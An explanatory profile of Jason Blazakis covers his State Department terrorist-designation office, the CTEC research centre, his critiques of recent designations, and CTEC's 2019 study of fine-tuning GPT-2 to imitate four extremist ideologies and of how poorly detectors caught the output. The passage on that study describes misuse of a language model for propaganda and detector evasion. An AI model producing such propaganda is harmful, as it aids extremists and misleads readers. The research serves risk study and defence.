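# Jason Blazakis: from terrorist designations at the State Department to extremist misuse of AI

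## Who is Jason Blazakis, and what did his State Department office do?

Jason Blazakis is an American specialist in terrorist financing and sanctions. From 2008 to 2018 he ran the State Department office that prepared terrorist designations, which are formal US government findings, with legal penalties attached, that a group, person or country is terrorist or sponsors terrorism. He then became a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, in California, and founding director of its Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC). Readers interested in AI are most likely to come across him through his work on GPT-2, a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and so produce text) that OpenAI released in steps during 2019. He co-wrote both OpenAI's report on the release and a CTEC study of how extremists could misuse the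 model. In a May 2026 interview with ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering staff, he warned that people who worship AI models, or who fear them as a threat to human existence, could turn to violence (*Jason Blazakis*, 2026).

### Career to 2018

His staff page at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, *Jason Blazakis*, lists his government jobs but dates only the last one. Most of the earlier dates come from *Jason M. Blazakis*, a profile on the website of LIBT, a London training provider, and are only as reliable as that profile.

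He worked at the Commerce Department's Technology Administration, though neither biography gives dates. LIBT lists him as a legislative assistant to Congressman Jim Saxton from 1997 to 2001, while the Middlebury page describes him as Saxton's national security adviser. In 2003 he joined the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for members of Congress. Both biographies describe his role there as domestic intelligence analyst, though *Border Security and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Blazakis, 2004), a briefing on the strengths and limits of flying drones along the US border, lists him as "Analyst in Social Legislation".

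He moved to the State Department in 2004. According to LIBT, he was posted to the US embassy in Kabul that year as a programme officer, then held a fellowship until 2005 and worked as an intelligence operations specialist until 2008. The Middlebury page instead lists the bureaus he worked in: Political-Military Affairs, International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs, and Intelligence and Research. It gives no dates, so the order he worked in them is unclear.

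In 2008 Blazakis took charge of the department's Counterterrorism Finance and Designations Office, which belonged to its Bureau of Counterterrorism. In a 2026 essay for HSToday, *A Quarter Century of Counterterrorism Finance, Unwound in a Year*, he recalled that the office sat in an annex across the street from the main building, and he called the work "national security's back office".

### Three kinds of designation

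The office prepared cases for three separate lists, which differ in who can go on them and who decides.

The best-known list is that of Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs), which covers only groups. Congress created it in 1996 by adding section 219 to the Immigration and Nationality Act. The Secretary of State decides which groups to list, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary and the Attorney General. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) sets out the three tests. The group must be foreign. It must engage in terrorism or "terrorist activity", or keep the capability and intent to do so. It must also threaten the security of US nationals or of the United States. Under the statute, US security includes foreign relations and economic interests.

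The law defines those two terms separately. "Terrorism" means planned, politically motivated violence against noncombatants. "Terrorist activity" means any of a list of violent acts, such as hijackings and assassinations, with little weight on motive. A group with no political programme can therefore meet the second definition in principle, but not through words alone. In a lecture reported by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, Blazakis said hostile rhetoric against the United States would not be enough without the capability to carry out attacks. He also said the State Department does not sanction domestic groups as terrorist organisations.

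The government designates individuals under Executive Order 13224, which President George W. Bush signed on 23 September 2001, twelve days after the 9/11 attacks. GAO's *Combating Terrorism* (2015), a review by Congress's audit agency, explains how State and Treasury share this authority. The Secretary of State lists foreign people and organisations that have committed acts of terrorism or pose a significant risk of committing them. Treasury can then list anyone who finances, supplies or otherwise supports someone already on the list. In practice State also lists every new FTO under the executive order, which allows Treasury to list the group's backers.

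The third list names state sponsors of terrorism, which are countries that the Secretary of State has found to repeatedly support international terrorism. The United States limits aid to these countries, bans arms sales to them and controls exports with military uses. According to LIBT, Blazakis also managed this portfolio, and his work related to sanctions against Iran, North Korea, Syria and Sudan.

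### What a designation does

The first effect of a listing is a freeze on the group's or person's assets. Any US bank that finds it is holding an FTO's money must retain it and report it to Treasury. The sums are small. GAO found that US institutions were blocking about $22 million linked to FTOs at the end of 2013, all of it related to 7 of the 59 groups on the list when GAO reviewed it in 2015. Al-Qaeda accounted for $13.5 million, Hizballah for $6.8 million, and Lashkar i Jhangvi, a Pakistani group, for $1,551. No one had reported any assets in the United States for the other 52 groups.

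Anyone under US jurisdiction who knowingly gives a foreign terrorist organization (FTO) "material support" commits a federal crime. Such support includes money, weapons, lodging, training and expert advice. In the lecture at START, Blazakis called this ban perhaps the most important part of an FTO designation and said that more than half of all US terrorism prosecutions involve support for a listed group. GAO counted over 80 people convicted between 2009 and 2013 of terrorism-related crimes that included supporting an FTO or training with one, but it gave no total for terrorism prosecutions, so Blazakis's figure is hard to check.

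Blazakis slightly overstated the penalty for material support in early 2026, when he said in *US Terrorist Lists*, on Middlebury College's New Frontiers podcast, that supporters can spend 20 to 25 years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* sets a maximum of 20 years, or any term up to life if someone dies as a result. GAO's 2015 review gave the maximum as 15 years, so it was lower for much of his time in office. In GAO's sample of people convicted of terrorism-related crimes that included material support, sentences ranged from time served to life plus 95 years, but some of those sentences also covered other crimes.

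Designation as an FTO also bars a group's members and representatives from entering the United States if they are not US citizens, and the government can in some cases deport those already there. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2013, consular officers refused 1,256 visas over involvement in terrorism or links to terrorist groups. Deportations were rare. Immigration officials told GAO of three in 2013 and 2014.

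Blazakis says foreign banks follow the American lists, although American law does not directly bind them, because they need access to dollars. To move dollars, a foreign bank usually needs a correspondent account at an American bank, and it risks losing that account if it serves someone on a US list. Foreign banks also tend to turn away people who are not listed. Blazakis gave ACAMS Today the example of a terrorist leader's wives, whom the United States never listed but whom a bank checking its customers would probably reject too. The $22 million is therefore a poor measure of what a listing does, and much of the effect falls on people about whom the US government has made no finding.

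### From an analyst's hunch to a public notice

Blazakis described the process to New Frontiers as it ran in his day, and GAO's official account matches his on nearly every point.

The designation process began when an analyst in the office, reading intelligence reports and open sources, had what Blazakis calls an "aha moment" and proposed a name. Proposals could also come from elsewhere in the department, other agencies or foreign governments.

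The analyst then wrote one page on who the target was, what they had done, when, where, and why it amounted to terrorism. The office sent this page to the Defense Department, the FBI, Treasury, Justice, the National Security Council staff and others, who had about two weeks to object. Officials call this the equity check. The agencies checked whether a listing might damage their own interests, such as an informant inside the group or a delicate negotiation. Any of them could place a "hold", which stopped the designation until that agency lifted it. According to GAO, an agency could do this at any point before the Secretary's decision. In 2017, while still in the post, Blazakis told an audience of compliance professionals that proposals often failed at this early check.

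If nobody objected, the analyst drafted the administrative record, the file of evidence and legal reasoning that must support the designation if someone challenges it in court. The record combined classified reporting with public material and addressed each legal criterion. Blazakis compares its size to that of a dissertation. Lawyers at State, Justice and Treasury then read every sentence and checked the citations. For an FTO, Justice and Treasury each had to sign a letter agreeing that the file was legally sufficient.

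After the lawyers finished, the long file went to the Secretary of State with a one-page action memo on top to sign. The Secretary could decline, because the law permits designations but does not require them. For an FTO, the department then had to notify Congress seven days before publishing the designation in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The penalties for material support took effect on publication. Listings under the executive order followed a similar but separate process.

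GAO reviewed all 13 FTO designations made between 2012 and 2014 and found that in every case State had considered other agencies' input and both letters of concurrence existed. This supports Blazakis's account of a process that ran on consensus. But the review covered only completed designations, so it cannot show how many proposals failed because of a hold, or whether the reasons for the holds were good.

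### The listing of Abu Dua

When New Frontiers asked for a case that listeners might know, Blazakis chose one from the early 2010s. After reading some sensitive intelligence, an analyst in the office proposed designating a man known as Abu Dua, who became the leader of the Islamic State under the name Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Blazakis credits his then deputy, Brian Coger, with putting the case together. The file had unusually good identifying information because American forces had detained the man during the Iraq war and recorded a lot about him, without realizing who he would become.

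Federal Register (2011) confirms the listing in its issue of 7 October 2011, which names Ibrahim 'Awwad Ibrahim 'Ali al-Badri, "also known as Abu Du'a", under Executive Order 13224. The State Department had announced the designation a few days earlier, along with a $10 million reward. An AFP report in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat dates the announcement to Tuesday, which that week was 4 October. According to a 2011 United Nations press release, a Security Council committee added him to the UN's own al-Qaeda list the same day. That listing obliged other countries to freeze his assets and bar him from travel.

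Four of the aliases for Abu Dua in the 2011 notice are versions of the name Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. This conflicts with Blazakis's account, in which everyone learned only some years later that the two were the same man. When the State Department listed him, it already described him as a top leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Nobody could have known then that his organisation would seize large parts of Iraq and Syria and declare a caliphate in 2014.

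The case also shows how the lists work together. Al-Baghdadi's group had been an FTO since December 2004, so helping it was already a crime. But only organizations can be FTOs, so al-Baghdadi himself had to be listed under the executive order. He was given no warning, on the ground that he could otherwise have moved his money instantly, though Blazakis thinks it very unlikely that he had a bank account, so there may have been no money to move. The case is a good example of the office identifying an important man early, but it is much weaker evidence that listing such a man can stop him.

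### How much credit belongs to the office

As director, Blazakis had no power to sanction anyone. His office sent recommendations to the Secretary of State, who made the decisions. LIBT's profile, which says he "sanctioned over 500 individuals and groups", is therefore wrong if read literally. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies described the job more accurately when it announced his arrival in autumn 2018, saying that he had advised the Secretary on sanctions.

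The office may have handled 500 cases, but that count is unconfirmed. The nearest official figure is from GAO, which reported that State and Treasury together had designated 806 individuals and entities under Executive Order 13224, including all the FTOs, by the end of 2013. That total covers 2001 to 2013, whereas Blazakis ran the office from 2008 to 2018, and it does not separate State's listings from Treasury's. The Congressional Research Service's tables show 34 groups added to the FTO list in the calendar years 2008 to 2018, among them al-Shabaab, Boko Haram, the Haqqani Network and several branches of the Islamic State. One or two at either end may fall outside his tenure, since the biographies give only years. Eight groups came off the list in the same period. If the figure of 500 is right, more than nine in ten of the listings behind it were of people and organisations under the executive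 order alone. It is unclear from the profile whether the figure includes any listings that Treasury made.

The office can fairly claim credit for choosing whom to propose, getting other agencies to agree, and building a file that three sets of lawyers would accept. Its share of the work was probably smaller in designating state sponsors of terrorism. The same bureau led that process, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General, but naming a country is a major foreign policy decision that an office director does not make.

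### Slowness

In 2017 Blazakis said a designation usually took three to six months, with the lawyers' review alone taking up to three. In 2026 he said it took months and in some cases years. Both statements could be true if only the difficult cases took years, but outsiders cannot check either against records. GAO studied how long the designations from 2012 to 2014 took, but State treated the results as too sensitive to publish.

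Blazakis admits that the pace caused "a lot of frustration" while he was director, especially when his office believed that it had found a real threat. After about eight years outside government he has come to value the rigour, because a listing does so much to the people it touches. (The department ended the office's designation work in July 2025, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Office of Counterterrorism Finance and Designations*, and he considers the listings made since that January far too hasty.)

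His change of mind is more persuasive for the delays caused by legal review than for those caused by holds. Months of legal review make it harder to list the wrong person, or to list the right one on weak evidence. But this protection is mostly one-sided, since the target has no lawyer taking part and, as Blazakis says, the government's lawyers were there to make sure that the government would win in court. Holds let an agency block a listing for as long as it liked to protect an operation or a diplomatic relationship, however strong the evidence against the target, and these delays did not make the finding more accurate.

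## What has he built and argued since leaving government?

Blazakis joined the Middlebury Institute in autumn 2018 to teach on its master's programme in nonproliferation and terrorism studies, and taught two courses on terrorist financing in his first semester. He also took over the institute's terrorism research, which had previously been run through the Monterey Terrorism Research and Education Program (MonTREP). MonTREP's researchers also taught as professors, and graduate students assisted them. When the institute hired Blazakis, it revived its research centre and renamed it CTEC, so he is its founding director under that name.

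### How CTEC works

Blazakis told the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in 2018 that CTEC would work in three areas. The first, threat finance and sanctions, continued his government work. The second was extremist messaging and terrorist use of the internet, where researchers would study a range of social media platforms to learn how messages move people to violence. The third was special operations, where CTEC would give people access to a database, run by the Middlebury College professor Orion Lewis, on where special forces deploy and how effective they are against terrorists.

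The centre's work on messaging led it towards technology. Posts across several platforms are too numerous to read by hand, so the research needs software and large datasets, and the companies that run the platforms have their own reasons to want the results. The company Logically, which tracks online disinformation, paid for a large social media data resource on how extremists organise and spread narratives. Abukins reported in *CTEC Partners with Meta to Support White House Initiative* that the centre also formed a partnership with Meta, announced at President Biden's United We Stand summit. The 2019 study of GPT-2 came out of the same line of work. CTEC now lists its three topics as extremism, "transnational emerging threats", and trust and safety, the field concerned with protecting users of online platforms from harm. It no longer lists special operations or finance, though students still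 write about terrorist financing.

CTEC's permanent staff is small. Besides Blazakis, the staff list includes research analyst Michael Broschowitz and two senior research fellows: J.M. Berger, who has written about extremism and AI, and Sam Jackson, who specializes in anti-government extremism. Students do much of the research as paid assistants. One student each semester can also hold the Michael Donnelly fellowship. Student fellows have more freedom than the assistants and are not employees.

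Grants, gifts and clients pay for this work. Gudbergsdottir reported in *The Terror File* that the Sarah Scaife Foundation funded the post of the centre's deputy director, Kris McGuffie, when CTEC had over a dozen student and alumni researchers. An anonymous donor later gave $2 million for staff, senior researchers and student aid. Blazakis called it the centre's most significant gift since 2018, according to Middlebury's *$2 Million Gift Will Fund Expansion of the Center on Terrorism*. CTEC also produces commissioned analysis for governments and technology companies, so some of its customers may be firms with a stake in its findings on online extremism.

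Blazakis introduces the student papers and highlights their criticism of the kind of work he did in government. One paper traces nearly four decades of fundraising by Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the Pakistani group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. It argues that existing designations and sanctions on the group are largely symbolic as long as governments don't target its protectors in the Pakistani state, a case he finds "compelling". He considers the attack on "follow-the-money orthodoxy" the sharpest part of another paper, which argues that tracing a transfer shows how value moved but not the sense of duty behind it.

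### Other posts

Blazakis also holds adjunct professorships at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland. His 2026 biographies at HSToday and Just Security, a website on law and national security, list these posts without dates.

In June 2026, HSToday called him a senior fellow at the Soufan Center, a research organisation founded by the former FBI agent Ali Soufan, but the Just Security biography leaves the post out. He may have held it since at least December 2020, when he published the last article on his Talking Points Memo author page, which gives him the title. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, also describes him as a senior adviser at the Soufan Group. It is unclear whether he still holds either position.

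### *Terror Disrupted*

Blazakis followed *The Mediterranean Connection* (2024) with a second book, *Terror Disrupted* (Blazakis 2025), which Cambridge University Press published in the winter of 2025–26. It gives an insider's account of how governments find and block terrorist money. It also covers the private firms that trace cryptocurrency and the trouble governments have had with the finances of the radical right.

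In his HSToday essay, Blazakis argues that financial controls work by making it slow and risky to move money. Banks file reports, governments freeze assets, and prosecutors charge supporters. No single measure has much effect, but he thinks sustained pressure from all of them does.

Blazakis argues that financial controls can be effective against a terrorist movement's overheads, even though its attacks are cheap, because it also has to pay for salaries, propaganda, recruitment and lawyers, among other things. By his account, the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa cost al-Qaeda less than $10,000, and the 2010 plot to blow up cargo planes with bombs hidden in printers cost its Yemeni branch $4,200. Banks have little chance of noticing sums like these.

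Blazakis credits American extremists with pioneering the present model of fundraising, from the Ku Klux Klan selling belt buckles by money order to the Proud Boys using the crowdfunding site GiveSendGo to pay for travel to Washington for 6 January 2021. Merchandise, podcast subscriptions and crowdfunding now bring in much of the money. Because most of it is legal and designations do not apply to domestic groups, the tools he knows best are weakest against these far-right movements. In the essay, he claims only that the system makes attacks "marginally harder, marginally slower".

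Blazakis's view of cryptocurrency is less alarming than the headlines. Hamas tried to raise money in Bitcoin and largely gave up once analysts could trace the addresses. He worries more about a government embracing digital assets while loosening the rules on ordinary finance, because criminals can then choose whichever route has fewer checks.

The publisher prints four endorsements, from Daniel Byman, Jessica Davis, Bruce Hoffman and Ali Soufan. All are well known in the field, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and Blazakis has been a fellow at Soufan's organisation.

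### Cartels and the line between crime and terrorism

Most of his public writing since 2018 has been about particular terrorist designations, and he has usually argued against them. In December 2020 Blazakis predicted that the outgoing Trump administration would list the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, to limit Biden's options on Iran. He argued that the listing would achieve little against the group and hinder aid during the world's worst humanitarian disaster, whatever exemptions the US allowed. The administration listed them the next month, and Biden's State Department reversed the decision in February 2021, citing the humanitarian situation.

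For years, Blazakis has opposed listing Mexican drug cartels as terrorist organizations. An undated article in his Defense One archive noted that officials under both Obama and Trump had rejected the idea because it gave them no new tools. In *Don't blur the lines by calling Mexican drug cartels 'terrorist organizations'*, he argued that the government should instead reduce both the demand for drugs and their supply. He reasons that terrorists want political change, as Osama bin Laden did, while cartels want money and don't much care who is president. He told New Frontiers that treating cartels as terrorists diverts resources from countering the people most likely to threaten the government.

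President Trump took a different view, and in January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14157, which described the cartels as a threat to the stability of the international order in the Western Hemisphere. The State Department listed eight groups the following month: six based in Mexico, the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and a Salvadoran gang. It added two Brazilian gangs in May 2026. In *The United States Designates Two Infamous Brazilian Gangs as Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, Konstantopoulos (2026) writes that the administration cited the gangs' attacks on police and military targets, drug trafficking across the Americas and criminal networks around the world.

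The administration has the stronger legal argument, since a violent gang with no political aims can still meet the statute's test of "terrorist activity". Blazakis's case is mainly about policy, and other experts share his doubts. Those surveyed by American University (2025) called the cartel listings redundant and ineffective, and warned of harm to US businesses. Drawing on his own field, Blazakis adds that banks must now report far more transactions with some remote link to a cartel, so analysts could miss a report that would have led them to an Islamic State financier. This is plausible, but he gives no figures. He also says that cocaine still flows and that federal drug prosecutions have fallen since the listings, but this is weak evidence against them because prosecutions can fall for many reasons.

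### Venezuela and Cuba

His objection became more serious when military force followed the listings. Blazakis laid out the sequence for Venezuela in Just Security's *The Pretext Behind the Trump Administration Labeling Cuba a State Sponsor* (2026). The State Department listed Tren de Aragua in February 2025. In July the Treasury sanctioned the Cartel de los Soles under Executive Order 13224, naming President Nicolás Maduro as its head, and in November the State Department also designated the cartel an FTO. About six weeks later, on 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and took Maduro to New York to face charges. The administration had also used the Tren de Aragua listing to help justify strikes on boats it said were carrying drugs.

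Officials presented the raid as the execution of a criminal case, and US prosecutors had indicted Maduro in 2020. Asked to rate from one to ten how well the "narco-terrorist" label fitted Maduro and Venezuela, Blazakis chose five. He said Maduro had documented links to several listed groups, but the government had not shown that Maduro controlled Tren de Aragua. He added that even a nine or ten would not have justified seizing a head of state at night.

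The order of events does not prove that the listings led to the raid, which might have gone ahead on the indictment alone. But Lawfare, a publication on national security law, makes a similar point to Blazakis's in more careful terms. It argues that a designation does not authorise war but can give a president legal and political grounds for invoking other powers.

He sees the same thing happening with Cuba, which has been on and off the list of state sponsors since 1982. Obama removed it in 2015, and Trump restored it in January 2021. Biden started to remove it again six days before leaving office, but Trump cancelled the move on his first day back. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has cited Cuba's sheltering of Colombian guerrilla leaders and American fugitives, its past support for Colombia's FARC rebels, and its friendship with Iran, Russia and China. Blazakis answers that the guerrillas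 came for peace talks at Colombia's request, that the State Department itself took the FARC off the terrorist list in 2021, and that sheltering fugitives is a real grievance but not sponsorship of terrorism. He still calls Cuba's government corrupt and repressive. His rebuttal is detailed and strong. His suggestion that the label prepares the ground for an attack, as he thinks it did before the strikes on Iran in February 2026, is more speculative, and he concedes that the administration's intentions are unclear.

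### Antifa

In September 2025 Trump signed an order declaring antifa, the loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. In it, he accused the movement of explicitly calling "for the overthrow of the United States Government", as quoted in Blaze Media's *No more games*. Blazakis at first took this for bluster, since no law provides for such a designation. He changed his mind three days later, when Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-7, telling joint terrorism task forces to prioritise domestic terrorism and calling on the Treasury's financial intelligence unit to target left-wing groups' money.

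Two months later Rubio listed four European groups: one German, two Greek and one Italian. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Terrorist Designations Show Latest Attempt to Target Domestic Enemies* found some evidence in the department's announcement that the groups had planned bombings and street violence in Europe, but none of a threat to Americans, which the statute also requires. When the reporter asked about this, a State Department spokesman replied that antifa had spent decades on a "terror campaign" of bombings, beatings, shootings and riots in America and other Western countries. Blazakis told the outlet that the listings risked "criminalizing ideology". He said they could let investigators infiltrate American groups while looking for foreign links, and that banks and social media companies would take notice too.

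The campaign continued into 2026, when Rubio invited more than 60 countries to a conference on left-wing terrorism on 16 July. That month he also announced a visa ban on foreigners accused of links to "far-left terrorism", though The Intercept (2026) reported more than three weeks later that it was still unclear how the State Department would use it. In *The Antifa Terrorism Threat Trump Describes Does Not Exist*, Blazakis (2026) pointed out that Germany and the Netherlands had found no evidence of the transnational movement Rubio described, and that some US intelligence analysts had declined to brief on it.

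A critic could reply that Blazakis was less worried when the government used its powers against the right. In 2019 he urged the tax authorities to strip hate groups of their nonprofit status. When the United States listed a Nordic far-right group whose most notorious attack was on a refugee centre in Sweden, he presented the listing as a sign that officials feared a rising threat at home as well as abroad. The cases do differ, since losing a tax exemption is not a terrorism penalty and a named organisation is a clearer target than a movement with no known leaders. But the four European groups are named organisations too, so his case against listing them depends on how little they threaten Americans and on what he thinks the administration means to do at home.

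### Speed and the courts

Blazakis thinks the government made these recent listings without the agreement between agencies that his office had to win. His main evidence is that the State Department listed eight groups about a month after the president's order, whereas a single designation could take his office months, and sometimes years. He suspects that other agencies are now told what will happen and by when, and that lawyers have to hurry. He is inferring this from outside government, and he words it as an inference. Officials could have moved quickly by reusing files from earlier reviews of the cartels, but it is hard to imagine other agencies having a real veto when a president publicly demands speed.

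He warns that rushed files could lose in court, but that may be less likely than he suggests. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a challenge by the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, held that judges could not review the Secretary's finding that a group threatens national security. That finding looks weakest for the four European groups. The statute also bars anyone on trial for supporting a listed group from contesting the listing as a defence. A challenge would have a better chance if it disputed the evidence that a group is foreign or engages in terrorism, but for violent gangs that evidence is not hard to find.

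### The end of his old office

The claim that the State Department ended his former office's designation work in July 2025 comes only from the wiki page cited earlier and has no official confirmation. There is some reason for caution, because Blazakis doesn't mention the office closing in his June 2026 essay, even though he complains at length about the dismantling of counterterrorism finance and recalls the office fondly. The department has also kept listing groups since the reported change, so someone there must still be preparing designations.

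The essay lists a series of decisions since January 2025. The administration paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, suspended penalties for US companies that hide their real owners, and froze aid that helped African governments fight jihadists. Blazakis grants that someone could defend each decision separately, but he objects that together they lower the friction on which the whole system depends. He went further in *Disrupting terror finance, with the Middlebury Institute's Jason Blazakis*, an April 2026 ACAMS Today podcast, saying that lost resources and the lower priority given to terrorism had put the country at risk "in a way we haven't seen since 9/11".

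### The closure of the institute

Blazakis's institution is closing too. Middlebury's trustees voted in August 2025 to end the institute's in-person degrees by the summer of 2027. In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, Baucom, the college's president, called the decision purely financial. Enrollment had fallen from about 750 in 2011 to under 500, according to The Middlebury Campus' *What will it mean to close the Institute?* (2025). About 130 full-time faculty and staff stood to lose their jobs.

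A year later, on 19 August 2026, Soka University of America (2026), a private university in southern California, announced that it would take over the campus and continue some of the degrees from autumn 2027. These degrees include the master's in nonproliferation and terrorism studies, which Blazakis joined in 2018, and the master's in threat intelligence, where the Middlebury Institute's *Faculty* page lists him as a regular teacher. Middlebury expected the sale to close in September and said it would create opportunities for "some faculty and staff".

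None of these announcements mentions CTEC, and there appears to be no public statement about its future or Blazakis's post. Middlebury promised to keep every centre that covers its own costs, but the only one it has named is the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which Monterey County Weekly (2025) described as one of the few that do. Professors at the institute work without tenure, on contracts of up to six years. Middlebury has said it will honour contracts that run past June 2027 by giving the holders other work. CTEC was still publishing student research in 2026, with Blazakis as its executive director.

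## How did his work come to touch AI, and what did the GPT-2 study show?

Blazakis's work came to include AI through CTEC's research on extremist messaging. In 2019 OpenAI gave four research partners, including CTEC, early access to the largest version of its new language model, GPT-2, so that outside specialists could examine how people might misuse it. CTEC introduced the resulting paper on the Middlebury Institute's website, writing that the most radical communities are among the earliest adopters of new information technology. It expected language models to become "one of the main tools in extremists' information arsenals".

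### GPT-2 and its staged release

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. Software picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. GPT-2 learned to make these predictions from 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

Fine-tuning continues that training on a much smaller set of texts. The model keeps its general command of English, but its guesses shift towards the vocabulary, tone and subjects of the new set. A company might fine-tune a model on its customer service letters, and an extremist group could do the same with its manifestos. Fine-tuning costs little because the developer has already paid for the general training. It requires a copy of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its guesses,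 so publishing them makes it possible for other people to fine-tune the model.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared malicious uses. It chose a staged release, publishing larger versions over time so that people could study the risks in between. The version with 124 million parameters came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. This could only delay the spread of such models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

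Of the four partners, Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether fine-tuning makes a model's output harder to detect. CTEC studied potential misuse by terrorists and extremists. Under the sharing agreement, which OpenAI summarised in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI would review partners' work for safety before they published it. That is a sensible precaution for research on misuse, but it also meant the company saw findings about its own product first, and outsiders can't tell whether it asked for changes.

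Blazakis is a co-author of OpenAI's report *Release Strategies*. His name is not on the first version, from August. The November version lists 15 authors in descending order of contribution, beginning with Irene Solaiman of OpenAI, and Blazakis is 13th, between his CTEC colleagues Alex Newhouse and Kris McGuffie. His visible contribution is their study, which appears as an appendix. It would be a stretch to credit him with the policy of staged release, which OpenAI had adopted months before his name appeared.

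### One model for each ideology

The study, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, lists Newhouse, then an online extremism researcher at the centre, as first author, followed by Blazakis and McGuffie. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 for each of four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They then gave each model a series of opening prompts and collected about 50 texts from each, or about 200 in all.

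To test whether the fine-tuning had worked, the authors first looked at distinctive keywords, words that appear far more often in one body of text than in another. A model fine-tuned on jihadist writing should overuse the same words that jihadist writers do. The authors also tried topic clustering, in which software groups texts by shared vocabulary, with no information about which model produced each text. If the groups match the four models, the outputs differ in subject as well as in a few keywords.

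The models mostly passed. Their outputs used the vocabulary of the intended ideology, and the texts could largely be grouped by model, though one ideology did not separate cleanly in one of the tests. This is decent evidence that a small team could push GPT-2 towards an extremist ideology of its choice. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) later recalled in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that the team had used a rented machine of limited power to imitate a group without state backing.

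The tests are much weaker evidence that the output was any good as propaganda. Both use words as a proxy for ideology, which is unreliable because a news report about the Islamic State, or a sermon against it, shares much of the vocabulary of the group's own magazine. A rambling text that keeps contradicting itself could also score well. Only human readers could have settled whether the outputs made sense or sounded authentic, and the study used none. It also didn't test whether reading such a text changes anyone's mind, which is the harm that matters most.

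Later descriptions of the study sometimes overstated its findings. The main text of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* credits CTEC with a finding about "perceived humanness", which can only be measured by asking people. McGuffie and Newhouse wrote a year later that the 2019 work had shown GPT-2 could produce "convincing" manifestos. The manifestos may well have been convincing, but the researchers never asked anyone whether they were.

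### Catching a network instead of a post

The study tested zero-shot detection, which means using a detector on text from a model whose output it was never trained to recognise. The detector missed most of the machine-written text. The researchers argued that such a detector could still give an analyst reasonable suspicion that somebody was using a language model, because an analyst can look at everything a network of accounts publishes and doesn't have to judge each post alone.

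As an invented example, suppose a network publishes 1,000 machine-written posts and the detector flags only 2% of them. It would catch about 20 and miss 980, so it would be little use for removing the posts one by one. But suppose it also wrongly flags just one human-written post in 10,000. A network of human writers publishing 1,000 posts would then get 0.1 flags on average. Twenty flags would be almost impossible to explain by chance, so the analyst could be confident that the network was using machine-written text, even without being able to tell whether a machine wrote any particular unflagged post.

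All of this depends on the false-alarm rate. If it rises to 1%, the human network produces about 10 flags and the machine network about 20. By chance, only about one in 300 human networks would reach 20 flags, but an analyst who scans 3,000 of them would still find about ten that do. If ten machine-run networks are hidden among them, only about five will reach 20 flags, because 20 is their average, so two out of three alarms would be false. A network that mixes human and machine writing is even harder to detect. With 100 machine posts among 900 human ones, the analyst should expect 11 flags instead of 10, a difference too small to be useful evidence.

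So the argument depends on a very low false-alarm rate, and CTEC's detection sample was too small to establish one. A detector that wrongly flags none of 50 human texts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. It would take about 300 human texts with no false flags to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. Those texts would also have to come from real extremists, who repeat slogans and copy one another, so a detector that wrongly flags one text might wrongly flag others like it.

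OpenAI was considering a different task, filtering posts one at a time. In August it estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on fine-tuned models. By November it had built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which it said was too low for the detector to work alone. This doesn't conflict with CTEC's argument, because a detector too inaccurate to justify deleting a post can still be accurate enough to help an investigator decide where to look.

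### What the study did for the release decision

In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings could plausibly change its plan to release the largest model, but it did not specify what finding would be enough. It released the model in November. Its announcement listed five findings, with CTEC's result second, under the heading that people can fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. The others were that readers find GPT-2's text convincing, that detection is hard, that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and that the field needs standards for studying bias.

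Cornell's results seem to have mattered more. Its researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the average was 6.07 for the medium model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest. This reasoning covers only what the final release would add, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public. If the largest model was barely more believable, withholding it did little to protect people.

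CTEC's finding had no such effect on the decision because it showed only that misuse was possible, which was already true of the versions anyone could download. For the finding to count against release, the centre would have had to show that the largest model produced much better propaganda than the one before it.

Cornell's evidence is a limited guide to extremism. The study had about 200 readers for each model, and the difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. It also tested news stories, and finding a news story credible is different from being persuaded by a manifesto. The lack of known misuse was limited reassurance too, because good machine-written propaganda looks like human writing and the detectors were poor. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. It added that determined people could build such models themselves, which was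 probably the best argument for releasing the model.

CTEC's appendix therefore recorded a risk without delaying anything, as far as the published documents show. Recording the risk still had some value. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, later noted that most work on the misuse of language models had not seriously considered extremist propaganda, and named CTEC's follow-up study as the exception.

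### The follow-up on GPT-3

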